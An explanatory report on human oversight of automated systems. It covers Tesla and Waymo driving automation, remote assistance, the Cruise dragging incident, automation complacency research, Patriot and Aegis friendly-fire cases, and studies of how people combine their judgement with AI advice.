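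NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla reports crashes. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says the agency suspects that Tesla under-reports crashes in poor visibility. Companies must report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. But TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* says Tesla redacts the description of the crash and the software version, so outsiders can't tell whether the car was using Autopilot or FSD. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported more deaths in these redacted records.

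A crash in Katy, Texas, shows why it can be misleading to say that a driver-assistance system was "engaged". On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 that was reportedly using driver assistance hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). The NTSB later found that the driver had overridden the system by fully pressing the accelerator. Press accounts disagree about which system it was. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* calls it Autopilot, while Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, calls it FSD.

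On 13 October a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators hadn't confirmed that the system was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. If he was telling the truth, both the driving software and the checks on the driver failed.

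### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, and its sister organisation published studies of crashes and insurance claims involving Nissan and BMW cars. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that features such as emergency braking already prevent. David Harkey, the institute's president, described partial automation as a convenience feature, like heated seats.

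Tesla's supporters could reasonably object that these were older and simpler systems from other companies, but the benefit of newer systems would still be unproven. The evidence for emergency braking is much stronger. Like Auto GCAS in fighter jets, it usually does nothing until a crash is close, so the driver has to keep driving.

The safety of a Level 2 system also depends on how well it detects an inattentive driver. In 2024, the IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems and found one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. It wanted cars to check the driver's eyes and hands, escalate their warnings quickly and slow down if the driver still didn't respond.

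Many cars check whether a driver's hands are on the steering wheel by measuring small turning forces on it. This is a poor test of attention, because a driver looking at a phone can pass it with one hand on the wheel, while a driver watching the road can fail it by holding the wheel lightly. In another IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. Drivers had at least one hand on the wheel during about half of them. Over the month, drivers got better at responding before the warnings escalated, so they may have learned how to stop the warnings without watching the road more.

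A camera facing the driver can detect closed eyes or a long look at a phone, so it is a better check for a job that is mostly looking. But drivers can defeat cameras too. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an American congressman, complained that some Tesla owners covered theirs with a folded banknote or wore sunglasses, according to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật*, a Vietnamese news report. He was responding to an NBC News investigation that found dozens of videos of drivers apparently asleep in moving Teslas. The videos aren't evidence of how common this is, but they suggest that the checks sometimes fail.

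Even a perfect camera couldn't show whether a driver was thinking about the road. In a simulator study by Casner and colleagues, airline pilots let their minds wander even though they knew researchers were watching.

### How long does a takeover take?

Level 3 systems allow drivers to look away from the road and give them time to take back control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies, many of them in simulators. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when doing something that required looking away from the road, especially when holding a phone or tablet. They were faster in urgent situations and after practising a takeover.

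Drivers took longer to take back control when nothing urgent was happening. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 people in a simulator. The median response took about 4.6 seconds when the driver had nothing else to do and about 6 seconds when the driver had been reading. The slowest took more than 20 seconds.

A car travelling at 120 km/h covers about 33 metres every second. It covers 90 metres during an average takeover of 2.7 seconds, 200 metres during a 6-second takeover, and more than 660 metres if the driver takes 20 seconds to respond. If the driver then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about another 80 metres to stop.

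These times may also overstate how ready people are. Experiments usually measure the time until the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button, but someone can grab the wheel before understanding what is happening. The co-pilot of Air France 447 took the controls almost at once and then pulled the aircraft into a stall. Simulator participants also know they are in an experiment, so a driver on the road who has been answering emails for an hour could well be slower.

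At Level 3, the car has to drive those 200 metres itself. UN rules require the system to wait at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it starts bringing the car to a stop, except in an emergency or after a severe fault. Ten seconds is enough for most drivers in these experiments, but not all, so the car also needs a safe way to stop if nobody responds.

Asking the driver to take over works well for things the car can predict, such as the end of a motorway. It doesn't help if a mattress falls off a lorry 50 metres ahead. At 120 km/h the car would reach it in 1.5 seconds, so the car must deal with it alone. A Level 3 system therefore needs many of the abilities of a Level 4 system.

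### The few Level 3 cars

Companies have sold very few Level 3 cars. Honda leased 100 of its Legend saloons in Japan from 2021. Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot, an option for its S-Class and EQS, in Germany in 2022, and later offered it in California and Nevada. Drive Pilot first worked in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and Mercedes raised the German limit to 95 km/h in 2025. BMW introduced a system that works at up to 60 km/h in the 7 Series in 2024.

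By early 2026 private buyers had very few Level 3 cars left to choose from. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class that January, and BMW was reportedly dropping its system from the updated 7 Series. In December 2025 China had approved Level 3 models from Changan and BAIC on limited roads in Chongqing and Beijing, but only for use by selected fleets.

Weak demand is unsurprising, since drivers paid thousands of euros for a system they could use only on certain roads, at limited speeds and in good conditions. Mercedes shifted its focus to a Level 2 system that can also drive through cities. Its customers get help on many more roads but have to watch all the time.

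## Who controls a car with nobody at the wheel?

When a Level 3 car gets into trouble, its driver can take over, though perhaps slowly. A driverless taxi is a Level 4 car that may be carrying only passengers, or nobody, so its software has to handle whatever happens. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest American fleet, with several thousand cars in more than ten cities, and no single person can control any of them as fully as a driver could.

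| Who | What they control | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The car's software | Steering, braking and the choice of route | Take the car outside its service area |
| The passenger | The destination, and a request to pull over | Steer or brake |
| Remote assistance staff | Answers to the car's questions | Steer or brake |
| Field staff | Recovering a stuck car, if necessary by driving it away | Help before they arrive |
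| The company | The software, the service area and whether the fleet runs at all | React in the seconds before a crash |
| Regulators | Permits, recalls and restrictions | React in the seconds before a crash |

During ordinary driving, no one is watching the road remotely, ready to brake. Humans are therefore out of the loop for most of the car's decisions and rejoin it when the car sends a request for help.

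### Advice from a distant desk

A Waymo car that meets something unusual can send a question to a remote worker, whom the company calls a fleet response agent. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped* explains that the agent looks at live pictures from the car's outside cameras and may then choose a lane or propose a path. According to NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines*, the software can accept or reject the advice and does the steering and braking either way.

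In remote assistance, the car drives itself and a person advises it from a distance. In remote driving, a person at a desk works the steering and brakes over a data link. A car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in half a second, so a remote driver with a half-second delay is always steering from an outdated picture, and if the link fails, the car has no driver. Delay matters less in remote assistance, because the car can wait for advice and still brake by itself if somebody steps into the road.

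Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 that remote staff "provide guidance" and don't drive the cars, and that some of them work in the Philippines. Senator Ed Markey objected that the staff's information could be out of date, that the link could be open to hackers and that nobody knew whether the staff had American driving licences. Waymo told Tangermann that its remote staff must hold a car or van licence, and that it checks their driving and criminal records and tests them at random for drugs.

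Markey's point about old information would apply equally to an agent in Michigan. Peña described the agent's answer as "just one additional input", but when the car has stopped and is waiting for permission to go, the answer counts for much more and the agent is in the loop.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a report on a news aggregator, says that in January 2026 a Waymo stopped behind a school bus, then drove on after a remote agent mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. If that account is right, the software had stopped the car correctly, and the human check set it moving again.

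### Waymo's safety record

In the most recent peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* sorts crashes into 11 types. They found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent).

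Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, and allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, which is still large.

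Waymo's cars avoid crashes best where a driver's own mistakes matter most. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, and seven with pedestrians, against 93. Rear-end injury crashes, which make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, were only 48 per cent below the expected number. A cautious car can avoid pulling out in front of somebody, but it can do less to stop an inattentive driver from hitting it from behind.

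The comparison depends on the human benchmark. Waymo uses police-reported crashes from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because drivers don't report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. If the adjustment is too high, it overstates Waymo's reduction somewhat, but most of the reduction remains without it.

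A more serious complaint is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance data partly address this complaint. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than people driving the latest generation of cars.

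There is less fully independent evidence. Waymo publishes the identifiers of the crash reports it sends to the federal government, so outsiders can repeat its calculations. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) includes an analysis of federal data showing that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as it added cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a preprint, compares the mix of crash types for all companies that report driverless crashes. Its results match Waymo's research on which types fall most, but it lacks the mileage data needed to show whether driverless cars crash less.

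One company's record shouldn't stand for the whole industry. An earlier academic study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), compared crash rates in San Francisco and found a higher rate for the driverless cars of Cruise, then owned by General Motors, than for Waymo's. The comparison was rough because Cruise had reported only about three-quarters of a million driverless miles.

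Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful one. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average about three deaths in 271 million miles, with about a 4 per cent chance of none. A fleet with one death over that distance could be far safer than human drivers or somewhat more dangerous. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it isn't the right benchmark for city taxis. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so older versions no longer in use drove some of its miles.

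The figures have two other limits. Analysts told Quartz (2026) that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The figures also measure the safety of the whole operation, including remote staff and managers who keep cars off roads the cars can't handle, so they don't measure how safe the software would be without those people.

### Tesla and the others

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with employees in the passenger seats. Some of its Model Y taxis still carry human safety monitors, according to The Standard's *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (2026), a Reuters story. A monitor who can stop the car is on the loop. The crashes he prevents don't appear in the statistics, so a fleet with monitors and one without can't be compared by crash rate alone.

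The Cybercab, which Tesla began using for paid rides in Austin in September 2026, has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody aboard can drive it in an emergency. Reuters described the fleet as small, while ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) put it at about 1,000. Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, told senators at the February hearing that the company's remote staff played a similar role to Waymo's. Amazon's Zoox also runs taxis without steering wheels, and the Chinese technology company Baidu has offered rides with nobody at the wheel in Wuhan since 2022.

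### When stopping is dangerous

A driverless car that can't safely continue has to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over, or by stopping in its lane if it can't. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that these cars generally stop and request remote assistance when they can't determine what to do. Stopping is a sensible default because a stationary car can't run anyone over, but pulling over first requires the car to drive a little further.

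On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her as well and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it drove about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching about 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

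Cruise's remote staff had no chance to prevent this. The first video the car sent them lasted 14 seconds and ended before the dragging, according to the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, and the company received the full recording only hours later. A driver who had just hit somebody would probably have got out to look. The software had no equivalent step, although the car could have waited for a person to confirm that the way was clear. Cruise later recalled 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay put after such a collision.

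What Cruise told regulators hurt the company as much as the crash did. When its staff met officials the next day, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to the law firm. The staff tried to play the full video, but connection problems interrupted it in some meetings, and they didn't bring up the dragging themselves. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had seen footage only up to the car's first stop. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and the company later admitted to filing a false report.

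On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide two days later, and General Motors stopped paying for the taxi business in December 2024.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation blacked out much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, as the law requires of human drivers, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day. They also sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the traffic jams.

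Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The distinction is useful, but the two aren't entirely separate, because the software determined when a car requested help. Each car was following a cautious rule that had worked when few others needed help.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard if the system treats every car as a separate case. Waymo suspended the service. Head Topics reported that workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes. If each recovery takes half an hour, ten field teams would need more than three hours to retrieve 63 cars, even without traffic delays.

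### How many helpers does a fleet need?

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars and each needs one minute of help an hour. That is enough work to keep about 17 people busy. The company needs more than 17 because requests don't arrive evenly. But if the cars get into difficulty independently, requests rarely bunch up much, and a shift of 30 could answer every one immediately about 99.9 per cent of the time.

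If the power then fails and each car sends ten times as many requests for help, the work rises to 10,000 minutes an hour, which would take about 167 people. The 30 on shift can handle 1,800 minutes, so after an hour 8,200 minutes of requests are waiting. Even if power and normal demand return at that point, the shift has only 800 spare minutes an hour and would need more than ten hours to clear the backlog. A shift of 17 would need nearly 19 days to clear its backlog.

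In practice, many requests would lapse, and the company would take cars off the road. But stalled cars create problems for the cars behind them, which then send their own requests for help, so demand could rise faster than calculated.

Hiring more people for an average day does little about this, because the cars all need help for the same reason. Missile-warning sensors that share a fault fail in a similar way.

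A company could keep 167 people on duty, but about 150 of them would usually have nothing to do. Or it could make the cars request help less often. Waymo announced this change after the power cut, saying it would give its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This saves time but removes a human check from an unusual situation. It might be better to answer once for the whole fleet, so that an agent who has established that the lights are out across a district doesn't have to tell each car separately. Somebody would still have to look at any junction where an officer was directing traffic.

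The company can also withdraw cars before the queue grows too long to manage, but it would lose fares, and passengers may most need a ride when the trains have stopped too. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. A regulator could, for example, require a company to show that it can handle a citywide surge, or at least clear the streets quickly, before it adds more cars. Waymo's cars also disrupted traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

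### What regulators can stop

Cruise lost its permits, but a regulator can also restrict where a fleet may drive. On 11 November 2026 the California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept driving into construction zones where people were working. Three had entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

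Waymo had already stopped offering freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 cars for new software after similar incidents in April and May, but the incursions resumed after it returned to freeways. The DMV says the ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo has suspended freeway service in other states too, but it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

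Waymo said that the recent encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in its crash statistics, which also exclude freeways. Its excellent record on city streets is therefore compatible with the DMV's order. A car that drives past road workers without hitting them has still put them in danger, and they cannot know whether it has detected them.

The federal government has less power to act in advance. In most other countries a new kind of vehicle needs approval before it goes on sale, but American manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting the safety standards. Only hours after paid rides in the Cybercab began, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified it. The agency can order recalls, but a recall of a driverless car usually means a software update, and somebody then has to check whether the update works.

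Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta slowed or stopped for school buses, then drove past while the red lights were still flashing. NHTSA began investigating in October 2025. In December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars over the problem, whose software it had finished updating in November. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The NTSB is running a separate investigation, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

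Outsiders supplied much of the evidence. The Austin school district documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a pupil was crossing. Waymo says it has greatly improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but school buses weren't running for a good part of that time because of the summer holidays.

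## Why do people miss the errors of machines they watch?

Uber's test operator and many of the Tesla drivers in NHTSA's files failed at the same task, checking a machine that was usually right. Psychologists had studied that task for decades before these cars existed. The best-known explanation of why it is so hard comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants and cockpits.

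### The work left over

Bainbridge argued that engineers often automate a task because they think people do it badly, but leave people the parts that nobody has worked out how to automate. These include noticing that the machine has failed, finding out why and taking over. This work is rare and difficult, and operators no longer get the practice that the easier work gave them.

An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has spent years only watching may be a beginner again. He also takes over when something has already gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual. The airline pilots studied by Casner and colleagues kept more of their hand-eye skill than this would suggest, but they had trouble keeping track of the flight.

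Operators also need to know what the process has just been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to respond to an alarm within seconds can't do that.

If a company installs a computer because it can weigh more information than a person, and do it faster, the person watching it can't repeat the calculation to check it. He can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable. The computer may also hide a growing problem by compensating for it. The autopilot of the China Airlines 747 that dived in 1985 had been holding the wings nearly level against the uneven thrust, so the crew didn't see how much correction the aircraft needed. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

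She supported these points with reasoning and a handful of small studies. Experiments before and since have tested several of them.

### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer that jumped round a blank dial once a second. About 12 times each half-hour, the pointer made a double jump, and they had to press a key. They missed roughly 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

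Bainbridge concluded from such work that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. This slightly overstates the problem, since Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end. But a safety case that assumes a person will notice everything would be badly wrong after 30 minutes.

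Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, the 24 adults that Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* had a machine to rely on, though it sometimes failed. On a computer screen, they steered a moving target back to the centre, kept two fuel tanks at the right level and supervised four gauges. The gauges developed 16 faults in every ten-minute block, and a program corrected most of them. If it missed one, the volunteer had ten seconds to press a key.

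The program's reliability stayed constant for half the volunteers. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some of these volunteers and nine for the rest. For the other half, the number it caught alternated between 14 and nine. All the volunteers knew that the program was imperfect and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

The volunteers whose program varied in reliability soon caught more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. Those whose program had steady reliability stayed far below that, at about a third by the figures usually quoted for this work. Surprisingly, whether the steady program was good or poor made no significant difference. But each of those two subgroups had only about six people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

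Researchers call this effect automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine less closely the more reliable it has seemed. The term unfairly suggests that the volunteers were lazy. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task. With three tasks, they had to divide their attention, and the gauges seemed not to need watching. The experimenters had also told them to focus on the other two tasks. Many people who supervise machines at work have other tasks that need their attention too.

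Engineers who make a machine more reliable cannot assume that its supervisor will still catch the same share of its errors. Suppose a machine makes ten errors in 1,000 decisions and its supervisor catches 80 per cent of them, so two get through. Engineers then cut the errors to one in 1,000, and the supervisor, who now rarely sees one, catches only 30 per cent. The system is safer, because 0.7 errors per 1,000 decisions get through instead of two. But a company that still assumed 80 per cent were caught would expect only 0.2 to get through, and the true rate would be three and a half times that.

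### Following a wrong instruction

Psychologists call it an error of omission when a supervisor fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and an error of commission when he does something wrong on the machine's instructions. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues produced both kinds of error in the laboratory.

In one experiment, students watched a set of gauges, and half of them also had a computer that pointed out important changes. When the computer failed to mention a change, students who had it responded only 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for students who had just the gauges. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, about two-thirds of the students did it, even though they had been told that the gauges were always right.

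Professional pilots did no better when a simulator gave them a false engine-fire warning. The other engine instruments looked normal, but all the pilots who got the warning shut the engine down. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there. Pilots have good reason to take a fire warning seriously, so shutting down the engine is not in itself foolish. The false memories are more worrying because they suggest the warning changed what the pilots believed they had checked.

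In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments to see what happens as machines take over more of a task. Routine performance improved and workload fell, but when the automation failed, people who had more of it performed worse and understood less of the situation. The losses were greatest once a machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do, which are separate functions in the four-function model from 2000. A missile-warning display that only sorts the data is therefore less likely to mislead its users than one that also recommends a launch.

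### Patriot and Aegis

Two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, provide examples of this outside the laboratory. Both find aircraft and missiles by radar, classify them and guide missiles to intercept them. Each can either wait for a person to approve a shot or fire by itself unless a person stops it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Both airmen in the Tornado died. On 2 April, the system misidentified a US Navy fighter as a ballistic missile, and the fighter's pilot was killed. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

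Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, blame the Army's habits as much as the Patriot missile system itself. Official guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves little time to decide. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. The Patriot also had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 incidents, however, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the shot at a wrongly identified target.

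John Hawley, an Army research psychologist who studied the Patriot crews after the war, gave a similar explanation. He thought the Army had treated automation as a substitute for expertise, when supervising a complicated system requires more expertise. The crews had nothing to do for long stretches, then had a few seconds to overrule a computer. They had not learned when its classifications were likely to be wrong, although earlier tests had shown that it could mistake aircraft for missiles. Kahn and colleagues quote another assessment, that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff "is de facto a fully automated system".

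The Navy relies more on its sailors. Several of them help identify each radar contact on an Aegis ship, and they can do it by hand even when the system is running automatically. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction. But doubting a machine doesn't necessarily make people cautious about shooting. The same manual told crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if they were short of time and had no valid reply from it.

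In July 1988, while fighting Iranian boats, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. Kahn and colleagues say that the crew didn't seem to recognise the correct information. A later paper led by Kahn says that the crew rejected it. The earlier wording is safer, because "rejected" implies that the crew had taken the information in.

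The two services used similar machines in very different ways, but comparing them can't show whose way is safer. The systems faced different threats, and nobody has counted how often each service's crews correctly overruled the computer.

### A test in nine countries

Most of these experiments used small groups, often students. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

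When the suggestion came from an AI, people who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time. Those with some background in AI did so 25 per cent of the time, and those with the most did so 16 per cent of the time. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they learn more.

The pattern is plausible, but the study measured how often people changed their answers, regardless of whether the advice was right. Participants averaged 53 per cent in the practice rounds, when guessing would have given them 50. It is sensible for someone who is nearly guessing to follow an algorithm described as extensively tested. Few participants had a strong background in AI, so the drop at the end of the curve is less certain than one might expect from a study of 9,000 people.

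Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the public switched to the AI's answer in about 18 per cent of the cases where it was wrong, compared with about 8 per cent for the cadets.

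This is encouraging for armies, and the researchers suggest that the cadets' training helped. But the cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right during practice against 52 per cent for the public. The statistical model adjusts for that and still finds a difference, but it can't separate the effect of West Point's training from the kind of person West Point admits. The public took the test in 2022, before chatbots were common, and the cadets took it in 2025. The advice was wrong half the time, so neither group had to watch for a rare failure.

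### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore machines that are right, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. The cadet study reports that this was far more common than automation bias, occurring in about 45 per cent of trials with AI advice in both groups. That figure is probably much too high. Each cadet did five easy rounds, and on average four in nine of those rounds came with advice from an AI, for a total of about 524 trials. The researchers analysed 516, so they can't have left out the many trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept his answer would apparently count as rejecting good advice.

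Better evidence comes from experiments that also measure how well the AI does alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments. In more than 95 per cent of the systems covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The table shows the share of correct answers in two tasks from one set of experiments. Both tasks used the same kind of display, and the AI was equally accurate in each.

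| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People would have scored 73 per cent on the hotel reviews if they had always copied the AI. They scored lower because they overruled it too often when it was right. With the birds, they knew enough to tell when the AI was wrong, and people and the AI together did better than either could alone.

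Across all 106 experiments, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The second gap was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians consider small, but it depended heavily on which of the two was better. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

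Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI and found the same pattern in almost entirely different studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller number of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

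For the 2026 analysis, AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second AI from a different developer agreed closely with the first, though the two could share mistakes. The match with the earlier analysis, which people compiled by hand, is therefore reassuring.

These averages suggest that adding a person to a superior machine is unlikely to produce more correct answers. They are weaker evidence about safety, because most of the experiments count every error equally. A supervisor who introduces ten harmless errors and prevents one fatal one lowers the average score but may still be worth having.

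### Why "pay more attention" fails

Telling operators to pay more attention, as managers often do after an accident, may not be enough. The volunteers in the 1992 experiment knew they had to catch the program's failures, but most of those whose program had constant reliability still missed many of them. Bainbridge observed that making operators write down readings doesn't force them to notice anything either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

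The operator's experience on the job also works against the instruction. Suppose a clerk checks 200 computer decisions a day and one in 10,000 is wrong. He will find an error about once every 50 working days. The rest of his checks will seem to have been unnecessary, and his manager may be measuring how many he completes.

Motivation makes some difference. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that students made fewer errors if they expected to have to justify the accuracy of their decisions. But that was in a laboratory session, where the machine never went long without an error. The effect probably would not last through months in which the machine made no errors.

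### What might work instead

If errors are too rare to keep people alert, an organisation can add artificial ones. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards. This at least measures how many a screener catches. Most people who oversee machines never learn how many errors they catch. It is less clear whether adding errors makes people better at catching real ones. In the 1992 experiment, volunteers who faced seven faults missed by the machine in each block were no better at spotting them than volunteers who faced two.

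Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Test cases also have to stay out of the live system. In November 1979, a simulated attack got into NORAD's live system and caused alarm.

Another common suggestion is for the machine to show how uncertain it is. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from displaying an AI's confidence or explaining its answers. The 2026 meta-analysis found that people gained more from AI that explained itself, but this was an exploratory comparison between different studies. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been thoroughly tested (8.5 per cent of the time against 4.6), though that adviser was no more accurate than the other. Because confidence labels influence people, they help only if they are true.

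Making people decide before they see the machine's answer should stop them from adopting it without thinking. Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard found in 2021 that measures of this kind reduced reliance on wrong AI advice, although people disliked the ones that worked best. The effect is only partial, since everyone in the aircraft experiments had to answer first and members of the public still switched from correct answers to wrong ones. Answering first also takes time, which a Patriot crew may not have, and people who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice.

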